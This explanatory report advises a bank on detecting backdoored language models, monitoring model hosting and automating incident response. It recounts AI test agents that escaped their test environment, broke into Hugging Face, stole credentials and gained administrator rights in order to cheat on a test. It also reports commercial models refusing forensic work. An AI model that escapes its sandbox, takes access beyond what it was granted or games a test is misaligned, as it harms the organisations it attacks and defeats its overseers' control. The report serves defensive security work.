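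BAIT, a backdoor detector from the TrojAI programme, tries each token in the vocabulary as the possible start of a hidden reply and checks whether the model then continues with unusual certainty regardless of the prompt. In tests on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored, it achieved an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, meaning a randomly chosen backdoored model would score as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one about 98% of the time. In one TrojAI round it scored a perfect 1.00.

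Yet the same report calls large language models a "security crisis" and traditional detection methods obsolete. This warning is compatible with BAIT's results because it concerns triggers such as an abstract concept or the course of a conversation, while BAIT was tested on fixed trigger phrases and fixed replies. BAIT also did worse in Microsoft's tests, which suggests that its success depends partly on which models and backdoors researchers test it on.

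Reese and colleagues add that clean models can develop "natural trojans", unplanted weaknesses that a particular input activates. A scanner may therefore find a working trigger in a model that nobody tampered with. The bank should still keep such a model out of service, but should not conclude from the trigger alone that there was an attack. Removing a backdoor without damaging the model remains an unsolved problem, so replacing the model is safer than repairing it.

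Recent work suggests that reading the weights may still be useful. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) ranked the tokens in the vocabulary using a statistic calculated from the weights of fine-tuned models, without running them. The top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. The method did worse on eight models trained to resist it, although the trigger still ranked first in at least one of the places examined in each model. Both base models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, are far smaller than the bank's, and TrojAI found that weight analysis worked less well as models grew.

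### Tests on internal activations

A trigger can change a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, before the bad answer appears. A linear probe is a simple classifier that takes these numbers as input. Researchers build one by running pairs of contrasting prompts and finding the average difference in activations within the pairs. They then use the probe to measure how far each new request shifts the activations in the direction of that difference.

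*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which such probes detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with a ROC-AUC above 99%. Some of the probes used generic prompt pairs that contained no information about the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues object that activation methods need prompts that trigger the backdoor, and an operator doesn't have them. The objection is strong if the bank wants to scan a model before approving it. It matters less on a running server, where a probe can examine every request and the attacker eventually supplies the trigger.

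It is uncertain how well a probe trained on one backdoor would recognise another. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in which fixed triggers made the model switch from English to French or German. Internal features separated triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but the researchers already knew the triggers. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examined another 8-billion-parameter model, in which a nine-token Latin trigger switched the output from English to French. Probes for identifying language still classified the triggered text as English through the middle and later layers, so a monitor checking those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

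### Combining records with tests

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) concludes that testing only a model's answers is unlikely to uncover even a basic backdoor. It recommends protecting the infrastructure, auditing training data, testing the finished model, and restricting what the model can do in service. It advises developers to test both answers and internal workings at every checkpoint (a version of the model saved during training) and to keep signed records of each checkpoint's data sources, settings and test results. For models in service, it recommends that more than one person authorise each deployment and that operators periodically check the served weights against an approved hash.

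Combining methods helps if they fail in different situations. If an intruder replaces the bank's model, a hash comparison detects the replacement even if the new model answers every test prompt normally. If someone changes a routing rule that no manifest covers, the hashes still match, but a comparison of answers may reveal the change. If a scanner finds a backdoor that the developer's own training introduced, signed records let the bank identify every other model derived from the same source. The developer can test earlier checkpoints to find when the backdoor appeared.

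The combination fails if the backdoor was in the original release and no scanner can find it. The bank can then use the records to prove only that it has preserved a backdoored model. Training-data audits might fill this gap, but the report's evidence is discouraging. It cites research in which 250 poisoned documents, or about 287,000 tokens, were enough to plant a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that if a filter removed 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker would need 287 million poisoned tokens, which is only 0.0003% of a 100-trillion-token training set.

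They also describe poisoned data that an AI reviewer failed to filter out even after being told exactly how the attack worked. In other research, models acquired backdoors even though neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour appeared in the training data. A data audit that looked for either one would miss such a backdoor. Microsoft's scanner would probably miss it too, because the model would have no memorised trigger to repeat.

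Adding random noise to a model's weights causes a visible drop in performance, but Guo and colleagues' targeted bit flips had much less effect on unrelated questions, so average performance might barely move. Banerjee and Aarne's claim that direct edits to weights are relatively easy to detect from a drop in performance is therefore too strong. The report's advice to compare hashes still holds.

The bank also can't follow much of the advice itself. Only the developer can provide a detailed record of training, and Banerjee and Aarne expect that storing a record of every training step would create major storage bottlenecks. The bank can instead add the scanners it used, their results and the names of the approvers to its own manifest.

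The report's formal recommendations, all for the US government, include voluntary security standards, a centre for sharing information about threats, and exercises in which expert teams attack AI companies. A proposed research programme would set teams that plant backdoors against teams that look for them. This would address a weakness in Microsoft's evidence, since its researchers planted 45 of the 47 backdoors themselves and designed none of them to defeat the scanner.

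Until such tests exist, the bank should assume that an approved model might contain a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne suggest giving such a model narrow tasks, running it in an isolated environment and logging what it does. If the bank's model can draft a payment but cannot send one, triggering a backdoor doesn't move money by itself.

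## How is the hosting environment monitored, and what did the 2026 Hugging Face intrusion show?

Most checks on a model's files, memory and answers can detect a change only after someone has made it. To alter the bank's model, intruders first have to log in somewhere, find the model and get permission to change it. These steps leave records in the hosting environment, and the bank may be able to use them to stop the intruders before they reach the model. Otherwise, the bank can use them to help identify who made the change and what else they touched.

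### Where an intruder leaves traces

| Record | What it covers | Event that could indicate tampering | Common harmless cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity logs | Logins, new credentials, changes of permission | An engineer's account logs in from an unfamiliar network and creates a new access key | The engineer is travelling |
| Registry writes | Uploads, deletions, changes to version labels | A person's account uploads a model, although only the build system should do so | An urgent manual fix |
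| Deployment changes | Edits to prompts, file paths, adapters and routing rules | A server's settings point to a different model file, with no approved request | Someone forgot to file the request |
| Container and system-call activity | Programs that start on a server and what they ask the operating system to do | Another program attaches to the memory of the program serving the model | An engineer is debugging |
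| Storage reads | Which account opened which file | An account opens a file of passwords that it has never used before | A new backup job |
| Outbound traffic | Where servers connect and how much they send | A model server contacts an address it has never contacted before | A software update |

All of these events also happen on ordinary days, so the bank can't treat any of them as proof of tampering. But some rules come close to giving proof. For example, Zhang and colleagues recommend an alert for every registry write that doesn't come from the approved account of the build system, the software that assembles and publishes new versions. If the bank's engineers never upload models by hand, this alert should rarely be false.

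Outbound traffic is harder to judge. Hugging Face has described an alert that warns its engineers when network traffic passes a set volume, partly to control costs. A similar alert could catch someone copying 140 GB of weights out of the bank, but it could miss instructions sent to a hidden program, which may take only a few kilobytes. The bank's model servers need to contact very few outside addresses, so the bank can list those addresses and raise an alert when a server contacts any other.

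An intruder who controls a server can delete its records, so the bank should immediately send each record to a separate system that the server's administrators can't edit. Large organisations usually already have such a system, called a SIEM (security information and event management system), which collects logs from many machines and searches them together. For performance data, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the events a program sent with the events that arrived. The same comparison would reveal missing security records.

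Detailed logs can also expose sensitive data. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a travel assistant whose logs store a customer's card number in plain text, where any employee with access to the logs can read it. The bank should remove passwords and customer data before storing a log entry, and record who reads the logs.

### What to record when a model is updated

Zhang and colleagues go further than most general monitoring advice by listing records for the model's own update system. The list comes from a position paper and is an untested proposal.

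For every update, they would record who submitted it, whether the signature on the new weights is valid, and whether the training job's settings match those the organisation approved. In their example, an attacker poisons the data for a bank's automatic fine-tuning job, and the bank's system installs the resulting weights without anyone reviewing them. A signature check might not catch this, because the bank's own system produced the weights and would sign them as usual.

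The paper therefore also recommends measuring how much the weights changed. One measure is the L2 norm of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the old and new weights. Zhang and colleagues treat an unusually large result, or a change concentrated in one part of the model, as a possible sign of a backdoor.

The total alone is a weak test for a large model. Suppose routine fine-tuning moves each of the bank's 70 billion weights by 0.0001. The L2 norm is 0.0001 × √70,000,000,000, or about 26. An attacker who moves 1,000 weights by 0.01 produces a norm of 0.01 × √1,000, or about 0.3. That is about 1% of the routine figure, so if the attacker made the edit during the same update, the total would barely change. But each of those 1,000 weights moved a hundred times as far as normal, so the bank should record the largest single change as well as the total.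 Neither figure would necessarily expose poisoned training data, since training on it can spread small changes across the whole model, as ordinary fine-tuning does.

The paper recommends monitoring the servers for programs that attach to the serving program's memory, writes to model artifacts by privileged accounts, and changes to the settings that determine which model file and libraries are loaded. It describes an intruder with full control of a container who edits the system prompt in memory. The files on disk would all still match their hashes, so the attempt to access that memory may be the only trace.

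Zhang and colleagues propose logging every upload and label change in the registry and checking that each model came from a known, successful build. In their example, an attacker steals a registry credential and publishes a poisoned model under the label "latest", which a server then downloads at its next restart. The server was already set to download "latest", so its settings don't change, and an operator who watches only deployment changes would miss the attack. Checking the model's hash against the approved one before loading would stop it.

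### From a stolen credential to a changed configuration

Suppose an intruder has stolen the credential of an engineer at the bank. At 01:40 on a Sunday, the identity log records a login to the engineer's account from a network it has never used. At 01:52, the storage log records the account opening a file of deployment passwords for the first time in a year. At 02:15, someone without an approved request changes one server's settings so that it will load a different model file.

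The monitoring system can connect the three events if they share an account name. But the intruder may use a password from the file to make the edit under a second account. The system then needs another link, such as a network address that both accounts connected from, or a record that the first account had just opened the file containing the second account's password. Each record therefore needs to include the account, the credential used, the machine, the network address and an accurate time.

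A simple calculation shows why the combination is more informative than any one event. The figures below are invented.

| Event | Chance in an hour when an intruder controls the account | Chance in an ordinary hour | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Login from a new network | 60% | 1% | 60 |
| First use of a password file | 40% | 0.5% | 80 |
| Configuration change with no approved request | 30% | 0.1% | 300 |

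Suppose an intruder controls any given account in one hour out of 100,000. The login alone multiplies the odds by 60, which raises the chance of an intrusion to 0.06%. The configuration change alone raises it to 0.3%. If the events are independent, all three together multiply the odds by 60 × 80 × 300, or 1.44 million. The odds become about 14 to 1 in favor of an intrusion, a probability of 94%.

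However, the events may not be independent. An engineer called at night to fix a fault might log in from a hotel, open the password file and change the configuration without waiting for approval. If the events were independent, this harmless combination would occur once in 20 million ordinary hours. If it occurs once in a million hours instead, the probability of an intrusion falls to 42%. That is still ample reason to wake an analyst, who can check whether anyone reported a fault that night.

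Combining events also reduces the number of alerts. With 500 accounts, the bank has 12,000 account-hours a day. Alerting on every login from a new network would produce about 120 alerts a day, but three analysts can investigate only 72. Alerting only when all three events occur together would produce a false positive about once in 83 days. But a rule that requires all three would miss an intruder who logged in from the engineer's own laptop, so a running score is safer. Adding up the score over a longer period can help catch an intruder who waits a week between steps, but it also picks up more coincidences.

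### OpenAI's test agents inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face had a monitoring system of this general kind when AI agents broke into its production systems in July 2026. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, a language model sorted through the company's security records to separate real signals from daily noise, and correlating those signals exposed the intrusion.

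The agents belonged to OpenAI, which was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. They escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face without human direction. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat by stealing the test's solutions. OpenAI did not know at first that its agents were responsible. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI asked Hugging Face on 20 July to revoke some exposed credentials, and learned that Hugging Face had already done so because the intruder had used them.

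The agents got in through a malicious dataset, which let them first read files on a server that processes uploads and later run their own code there. On 27 July, Hugging Face published a second account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), with a detailed timeline. The passage Schneier quotes gives about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July.

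Hugging Face's monitors could not have detected all of these actions. According to the daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the 3,779 actions on 9 July went into escaping OpenAI's test environment and setting up a way to send commands. The timeline, as quoted in skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, puts the agents inside Hugging Face's own infrastructure for roughly two and a half days, which would mean they got in early on Saturday 11 July. Saturday was also the busiest day, with 7,677 actions.

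Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) gives times for the main steps of the intrusion that evening and the next day. The right-hand column adds where a monitoring system could have looked for each step.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | Where it could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Saturday 19:53 | Gained full control of servers, 11 in all | Container activity |
| Saturday 19:59 | Opened an internal database with a stolen credential | Identity logs, storage reads |
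| Saturday 20:23 | Read one stored item containing 136 production keys | Storage reads |
| Saturday 21:23 | Connected a compromised server to the company's private network | Identity logs |
| Saturday 22:43 | Obtained administrator rights through a shared credential | Identity logs |
| Sunday 23:08 | Obtained a token that could write to source code | Identity logs |

The first three steps took half an hour, and all were unusual for a dataset-processing server. A responder who acted within two hours of the first step might have stopped the agents from gaining administrator rights. According to noze, those rights covered several internal clusters (groups of servers managed together) because of an old configuration error in a shared account.

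The agents also kept changing their apparent identity. Intelliway reports that they added machines to the private network 181 times, always with a random name and a new address. A system that grouped signals by machine would have treated them as many unrelated new machines with little history. Grouping the signals by the key that admitted the machines would have been more revealing. ZenML's *Forensic Analysis of an Autonomous AI Agent Security Breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face has since added tools that flag tokens used from unexpected places.

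Lists of suspicious web addresses would also have been little help. The agents sent commands and data through ordinary public services, including public datasets on Hugging Face itself, and noze points out that such sites have excellent reputations. A strict list of permitted addresses suits the bank's model servers, but it would be harder to apply to a dataset-processing server, which has good reason to contact some of these sites.

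### The delay between a signal and a person

The published accounts are more definite about when Hugging Face cut off the agents than about when it first noticed them. According to noze, the last recorded action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday, after the security team had cut network access. By then the agents had held administrator rights for more than 39 hours.

The disclosure and noze's and ZenML's summaries of the later timeline don't give a clock time for the first signal or say when a person was alerted. The first signal presumably came after the agents entered on Saturday. The disclosure, dated Thursday 16 July, says the company detected the intrusion "earlier this week". If that means Monday or later, staff recognised the intrusion within about 14 hours of the last recorded action, and the agents had already had the weekend to operate.

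The disclosure presents the detection as a success for AI-assisted triage, but later accounts are more critical. ZenML writes that an AI security agent connected the signals, but that the system misjudged how serious they were and didn't call the person on duty. noze attributes the failure to a lack of correlation and says nobody escalated the alerts to the proper level. These accounts are compatible if the system grouped the signals correctly and then ranked the result too low. Hugging Face's response supports that reading, since it changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes "any day of the week".

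More detection rules alone would not have fixed this. Elastic, which sells security software, claims that its existing rules already cover the kinds of behaviour involved, such as code running unexpectedly on a processing server, theft of credentials and movement between clusters. They may, but Hugging Face's tools had also produced signals. The bank should separately test how quickly someone responds to an alert, by planting a harmless event that should be treated as serious on a Saturday night and timing how long it takes for someone to call back.

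In an article for the security training organisation SANS, Rob T. Lee explains that the early signs ranked so low because each of the agents' first probes looked too uncertain to pass the threshold for escalation. He recommends planting false credentials and fake servers (honeypots). Nobody has a legitimate reason to use them, so even one use is strong evidence of an intruder, and the monitoring system doesn't have to combine weak signals. Lee also argues that AI agents have trouble telling false credentials from real ones. An early, unambiguous alarm is more valuable against such agents because they don't pause between stages of an attack.

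Once engaged, the team shut down the vulnerable part of the dataset system, cut off internal network access and replaced credentials, including some for clusters the agents had not directly entered. Then it had to decide which servers it could still trust. The agents had scattered code from the security test across Hugging Face's systems, and some of it looked like a rootkit, software that hides an intruder's presence. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the team rebuilt any system it doubted, around a third of its infrastructure. The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote and Hugging Face contributed to.

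Rebuilding took substantial resources, but it let responders restore trust in a server without determining whether a suspicious file was harmless. Investigators can spend days on such a file and still be unsure. A server rebuilt from a known-good image can be trusted as long as the image is sound and the intruder has no other way back in.

### What "no evidence of tampering" covered

On 16 July Hugging Face reported "no evidence of tampering" with public models, datasets or Spaces (applications hosted on its site). It also said it had verified that its container images and published software packages were clean.

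In the passage Schneier quotes from the later, more definite timeline, the company states that the agents accessed five datasets connected with the test and that "no other customer-facing models, datasets, Spaces, or packages were affected". noze lists the checks behind this. Reviewers found no unauthorised changes to source code or to the automated workflows that build software, and the hashes of published container images and packages matched the expected values. The agents had read an internal database but not written to it, and network records ruled out bulk copying from it.

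The finding of no unauthorised changes presumably means that none entered the code Hugging Face uses. The agents did obtain permission to write to source code, and both noze and ZenML report that the agents opened at least one pull request, a formal proposal to change the code, which normally requires a branch containing the proposed change. ZenML adds that the company's execution policies blocked the attempts.

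The evidence for the models themselves is less direct. The container images and packages had matching hashes, but none of these accounts describes a similar comparison for the millions of public models. Most of those models had no publisher's signature, so Hugging Face would have needed its own trustworthy record of what each one contained before 9 July to compare against.

A search of the logs can find tampering only if the logs recorded it. The 17,600 actions are the ones investigators could recover, and Hugging Face says it deciphered most of the agents' encoded commands. A simple search had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding later revealed. noze lists "cleanup" among the agents' activities on the final day. Intruders with administrator rights may be able to delete evidence unless the logs are stored where those rights don't apply.

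On the other hand, investigators compared Hugging Face's records with the agents' own logs, which most victims don't have. They retrieved those logs during the response from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. Deleting entries from one set of logs would leave a mismatch with the other. Tampering is also unlikely given the agents' apparent goal, since altering other people's models would not have helped them find test answers.

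Outside evidence covers only a small part of the intrusion. SC Media's *Dead drops in public*, an article sponsored by HiddenLayer, analyses files that the agents stored in two public repositories. Its researchers retrieved 510 of the 544 files, but the files were uploaded over less than nine hours of a campaign that lasted about 108 hours. They also note that both companies' accounts are reconstructed from the traces the intrusion left in logs. No independent forensic report had confirmed Hugging Face's account when noze wrote its summary, although Hugging Face had brought in outside specialists.

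The agents therefore probably left public models alone, but this is not proven. The bank can check the models it uses if it recorded their hashes before 9 July, by comparing those hashes with the copies now on the hub. A match would show that the files are the same as when the bank recorded the hashes, but someone could still have altered a file and later restored it. To cover that case, the bank would also need to check anything it downloaded between 11 and 13 July.

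### Why the investigators ran their own model

Reading 17,600 actions by hand was impractical, so Hugging Face wanted to use language models for much of the forensic work. It first tried leading commercial models through their providers' services, but the models refused the requests. The investigators had to submit real attack commands and malicious code, and the providers' safety filters could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone preparing one. noze and ZenML identify the models as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

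Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. The team ran a quantised version on its own servers and used it to help work out how the agents had encoded their data, decode what they had stored, and build a tool for browsing their actions. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of days. Self-hosting also kept the stolen credentials in the logs inside the company, which would have been a good reason to prefer it even if the commercial models had handled the requests.

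The refusals were more than an inconvenience, because investigators did not know about most of the stolen secrets until they decoded the agents' data. If Hugging Face had replaced only the secrets it knew about, the rest might have remained usable. It guarded against this by replacing credentials broadly without waiting for a complete list.

Hugging Face advises other defenders to choose and test a self-hosted model before an incident. It runs the largest hub for open-weight models and so has a commercial interest in them, but the advice follows from what happened. Lee recommends the same and argues that applying to a provider for an exception is no substitute. SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack* mentions such exceptions at OpenAI and Anthropic, whose restricted programmes give approved defenders access to more capable models for security work.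 A bank that joined one in advance might avoid most refusals, but it would still have to send its attack logs to another company.

Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models. A filter that accepts anyone who claims to be investigating an attack would also accept attackers who make that claim. The Indian Express's *Hugging Face confirms data breach by AI agent* notes that security researchers had complained about these restrictions before the breach.

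An intruder with administrator rights could alter a self-hosted model before investigators use it. The bank should therefore keep the forensic model and its signed manifest offline, and run the model on machines that don't share accounts or networks with the systems under investigation. It should also test the model on old attack logs before an incident, to check whether it refuses the work and whether its summaries match the logs.

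## What can an automated response do, and how can it go wrong?

The agents inside Hugging Face held administrator rights for more than 39 hours before the security team cut them off. Software can revoke a credential or isolate a server within seconds of an alert, at any hour. If the alert is wrong, the software can shut down a healthy service just as quickly.

### From an alert to an action

Playbooks run on a SOAR platform (security orchestration, automation and response), which usually gets alerts from the SIEM that collects the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) explains that playbooks combine an organisation's plans for handling incidents with its plans for keeping the business running. Its examples of automated responses include quarantining a system, blocking network traffic and revoking credentials.

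If a hash check fails on one of the bank's servers, the verifying program sends a record containing the server's name, the file, the expected and actual hashes, and the time. The SIEM turns this record into an alert, and the type of alert determines which playbook starts. The playbook first checks conditions such as whether that server has an approved change request and how many other servers have failed the check in the past hour.

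It then sends each instruction to the system that can carry it out. The load balancer, which shares requests among the servers, stops sending requests to the suspect server. The cloud platform copies that server's memory, the ticketing system opens a case, and the paging service calls an analyst. Each instruction must come from an account with permission to give it. The playbook should confirm that each step worked, because a load balancer can accept an instruction and then fail to carry it out.

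An automated response needs an alert to trigger it. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a failed log search often returns no results, which staff can mistake for having nothing to report. It also notes that putting the SOAR platform on an isolated network protects it from intruders but may prevent it from reaching the systems it is supposed to act on.

The guidance advises most organisations to get their SIEM working well before buying a SOAR platform. This is sensible because a playbook acts on any mistakes in the alerts it receives.

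### What each response costs

The times below are rough estimates for the bank's 200 servers.

| Response | Speed | What it affects | Can it be undone? | Evidence it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revoke a credential | Seconds, though sessions already open may last longer | One person or program, or many if they share the credential | Yes, by issuing a new one | None directly, but the intruder may notice and start deleting logs |
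| Freeze registry writes | Seconds | New releases and urgent fixes; running servers continue | Yes, immediately | None, if the registry logs refused uploads |
| Quarantine a file | Seconds | Any server that tries to load the file | Yes, if the file is kept intact | The file's original location and timestamps, unless recorded first |
| Remove one server from rotation | Seconds | 0.5% of capacity | Yes | None if the server stays on; everything in memory if it restarts |
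| Roll back the model | Minutes for one server, an hour or more for all | Every user of the model, who also loses recent improvements | Yes, if the replaced version is kept | Altered files on disk and altered weights in memory |
| Disconnect all users | Seconds | The whole service | Connections can be restored, but missed work can't | The intruder's live connections |
| Delete an artifact | Seconds | Every server or rollback that needs it | Only if another copy exists | The altered file itself |

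Automatically deleting a suspect file has little advantage over quarantining it. Quarantine stops servers from loading the file just as quickly, and investigators can still examine it.

### One server fails its hash check

Suppose a scan of server 83 starts at 10:00 and finds at 10:07 that the weights have the wrong hash. The playbook takes the server out of rotation, then hashes the file again to rule out a reading error. Repeating the hash first would keep the server in use for another seven minutes, during which customers might receive answers from an altered model. Removing the server reduces the bank's capacity by only 0.5%. The playbook leaves the server switched on and blocks every connection except the investigators'.

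Next, the playbook saves what a restart would erase: GPU memory, main memory, the list of running programs, and the open network connections. Copying 140 GB of weights over a 10-gigabit link takes about two minutes. The playbook then copies the altered file and the logs. If the server is a virtual machine, the copy of main memory should come from the hypervisor, in case an intruder controls the operating system.

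The failed check covered only the file on disk, so investigators also need to examine the copy of GPU memory. If the weights in memory still match the hashes recorded at loading, the altered file has not affected the answers. If they don't match, the bank also has to review the answers customers received. The previous scan began at 09:00 and passed, so the file changed at some point in the 67 minutes before the alert, and investigators should start with the logs for that period.

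Meanwhile, the playbook scans the other 199 servers, which takes about seven minutes if the scans all run at once. It also looks up the unexpected hash in the bank's old manifests. If the hash belongs to last month's release, the server may have missed an update, although an intruder could also have restored the old version. If the hash is unknown, the Merkle tree can help locate the difference. A few scattered wrong bits suggest a failing disk, while changes confined to one layer look more like an edit. The pattern is only a clue, since some attacks also change just a few bits.

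If the other servers pass, the bank can restore the lost capacity. It builds a replacement server from a known-good image rather than just overwriting the bad file, because whoever changed the file may still control the original machine. The bank then copies the known-good model onto the replacement, verifies the model before loading it, and runs the fixed test prompts. The original server stays isolated.

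The service is now back at full capacity, but the incident remains open until investigators know which account changed the file, how the intruder gained control of that account, and what else the account could change. Otherwise, the intruder could tamper with the replacement in the same way.

All stolen credentials also have to stop working at the same time. After an intrusion at Trivy, an open-source security scanner, the project replaced its credentials over several days in March 2026. According to the advisory in Mondoo's *CVE-2026-33634*, an attacker with a token that still worked could have stolen the new credentials during that time. This may be how the attacker kept the access they used for a second, larger attack on 19 March.

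### Every server fails at once

Now suppose all 200 servers fail. With hourly scans spread evenly, a new failure occurs every 18 seconds. A playbook that removed each failing server would take away a fifth of the bank's capacity in 12 minutes and all of it within an hour. The playbook therefore needs a limit, such as removing up to three servers in an hour, then stopping and calling a person.

A failure on every server is also more likely to have a harmless cause. An engineer may have released an authorised update without recording the new hashes, or the verifying program may have a fault. But an intruder who replaced the model in the registry could produce the same alerts. Comparing the hashes helps to narrow this down:

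- If every server has the same new hash, the file probably came from a common source, such as an update or the registry.
- If the files still have yesterday's hash, the expected value has changed, and the bank should examine the manifest.
- If every server reports a different hash, the verifying program is the first thing to check.

While someone investigates, the playbook can freeze registry writes and deployments without customers noticing. It should also prevent automatic restarts, because servers that loaded the approved weights before the file changed are still using them. After a restart, they would either load the unverified file or, if they check hashes first, fail to start.

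The analyst looks for a change request and calls the engineer named on it. Even if the engineer confirms the update, an intruder could have replaced the file afterwards, so the analyst also compares the new hash with the build system's record. If the hashes match, a second person approves and signs the missing manifest, and every server stays in service. If nobody can account for the file, the bank prepares to roll back the whole fleet. If the model has access to payments or customer records, the bank can cut off that access immediately and leave the rest of the service running.

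A 2025 outage at the security company SentinelOne shows why software needs a limit on how much it can correct automatically. SentinelOne (2025) explains that on 29 May an old control system compared the company's network settings with its own record, misread the differences, and restored the settings in that record. The record was outdated and listed no network routes, so restoring it removed the routes connecting the company's services.

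The control system managed infrastructure and was not responding to an attack, but a rollback playbook with an outdated record could fail in the same way. Monitoring raised the first alerts after 13 minutes, and engineers found the missing routes after 50 minutes. They finished restoring them all by hand about six and a half hours after the failure.

Customers' computers remained protected, but Axios' *SentinelOne says services restored after hours-long outage* (2025) reports that the customers' security teams could not assess incidents or respond manually. The bank should have a way to control its servers that doesn't depend on anything its playbooks can switch off.

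### Acting on a mistaken alert

In April 2025, Microsoft Entra ID, a service that manages employees' logins, issued false alerts that users' credentials had leaked. The alerts locked people out of their work accounts at many organisations. Petri's *Microsoft Entra ID MACE Credential Revocation Tool Triggers Mass Account Lockouts* attributes the lockouts to a newly released app designed to revoke leaked credentials.

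TechRadar's *A Microsoft Entra security update is locking users out of their accounts* quotes a Microsoft notice that suggests an earlier precaution was involved. Microsoft discovered on 18 April that it was mistakenly storing some users' login tokens in its logs, and it invalidated those tokens to protect customers. The false alerts followed over five hours on 20 April. One administrator reported that the affected users had no suspicious logins and all used multi-factor authentication.

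A playbook could have used those facts. If one detector suddenly marks many unrelated accounts as compromised and no other record shows anything unusual, the detector may be wrong. The bank could require a second sign, such as a login from a new network, before locking an account that can't change the model. For an administrator's account, it might accept more false lockouts because the possible damage is greater.

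Playbooks also need a rule for when a check returns no result. In May 2025, a Palo Alto Networks service that scans customers' traffic for sensitive data stopped returning results in time. According to the company's *DLP Service Degradation* (2025), this triggered blocking for customers who had configured the service to block when results didn't arrive in time.

The bank faces the same choice if its verifying program stops working. A server that is starting up should refuse to load an unverified model, since the running servers can handle its requests. The running servers can keep serving for a limited time while an analyst investigates, because if they also shut down whenever a report was missing, a fault in the verifier would cause an outage for every customer.

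### Provoking the response on purpose

An attacker who understands a playbook can try to trigger it to cause damage. In October 2024, someone sent connection requests across the internet with forged return addresses belonging to Tor, a volunteer-run network for anonymous browsing (gus, 2024, *Defending the Tor network*). This made Tor's servers appear to be probing other people's computers. Automated systems sent abuse complaints to the companies hosting the servers, and SecurityWeek's *IP Spoofing Attack Tried to Disrupt Tor Network* reports that some of the servers went offline as a result.

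The attack temporarily took only a few servers offline and did not affect Tor's users. The complaints were automated, but it is less clear how many hosting companies suspended servers without a person reviewing the case. One volunteer, replying to gus, said one company closed his server directly, while another asked him questions first.

Forging a return address was enough because the attacker didn't need a reply. The bank can avoid this by blocking a user only on evidence from a completed, authenticated connection, though that evidence can still be wrong if the attacker has stolen the user's password.

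An intruder could exploit the hash checks in a similar way. Changing one byte of the weights on every server could make a playbook with no rate limit take the whole service down, even though the change would not give the intruder a useful backdoor. The limit of three servers an hour also protects against this. However, it gives more time to an intruder who really has tampered with every server, so somebody must be available to answer the page.

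### Rolling back to the wrong version

Rolling back is safe only if the older version is safe. Microsoft's *Detecting, investigating, defending against Trivy supply chain compromise* (2026) reports that in the second attack on Trivy, the attacker redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of a component that runs Trivy inside automated build systems. Anyone who asked for one of those versions received malicious code, even if the version had been harmless for years. OSV's *CVE-2026-33634* (2026) reports that the attacker also published a malicious new release of the scanner itself.

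An operator who distrusted the latest version and went back to an earlier version label would therefore almost certainly have received malicious code too. The bank should request the known-good copy by its hash, because nobody can point a hash at different code.

The correct file may also be unsafe. Rolling back a Mir2k model to its previous version would have removed the malicious template but kept the trojan. If the bank has rescanned its stored versions as detection rules changed, it will already know which ones to avoid.

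The rollback has to include everything that was approved together, such as the weights, tokenizer, chat template, adapters and system prompt. An old template combined with new weights may produce poor answers even though each file is genuine. The playbook also has to update the protected version record. Otherwise, the next scan would find a mismatched hash on every restored server, and the playbook would start removing those servers again.

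Rollback can also be slow. Sending 140 GB to each of 200 servers, 28 terabytes in total, takes about 37 minutes over a 100-gigabit link, before the servers verify and load the files. Storing the previous release on each server's disk avoids the transfer, but an intruder might have altered that copy too, so the server still has to verify it. NSA and its partners recommend a full evaluation before an operator deploys a different version of a model. The bank won't have time for that in an emergency, so it should evaluate its rollback version in advance and repeat the evaluation when the surrounding software changes.

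### Losing the evidence

A playbook that restarts a server before copying its memory may leave investigators unable to tell an attack from a memory fault.

Stored data can matter just as much. If a playbook at Hugging Face had deleted the agents' encoded data as soon as it looked malicious, the company might not have known how much the agents had taken.

The NSA guidance recommends immutable storage, which prevents anyone from changing saved logs. It also recommends "autonomous and irretrievable deletion" of models and keys after a process that exposes them. Deletion reduces theft, but during an incident it could erase what investigators need. To avoid this, the bank's playbook can place a hold on all files and logs connected with the alert, which suspends routine deletion until an investigator releases them. The bank should instead revoke keys immediately and keep only the records of their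 use.

### Turning the response tool against its owner

A response platform needs accounts that can isolate servers, revoke credentials and replace models. An intruder who takes over the platform can do all of these things, and their actions may look like ordinary incident response.

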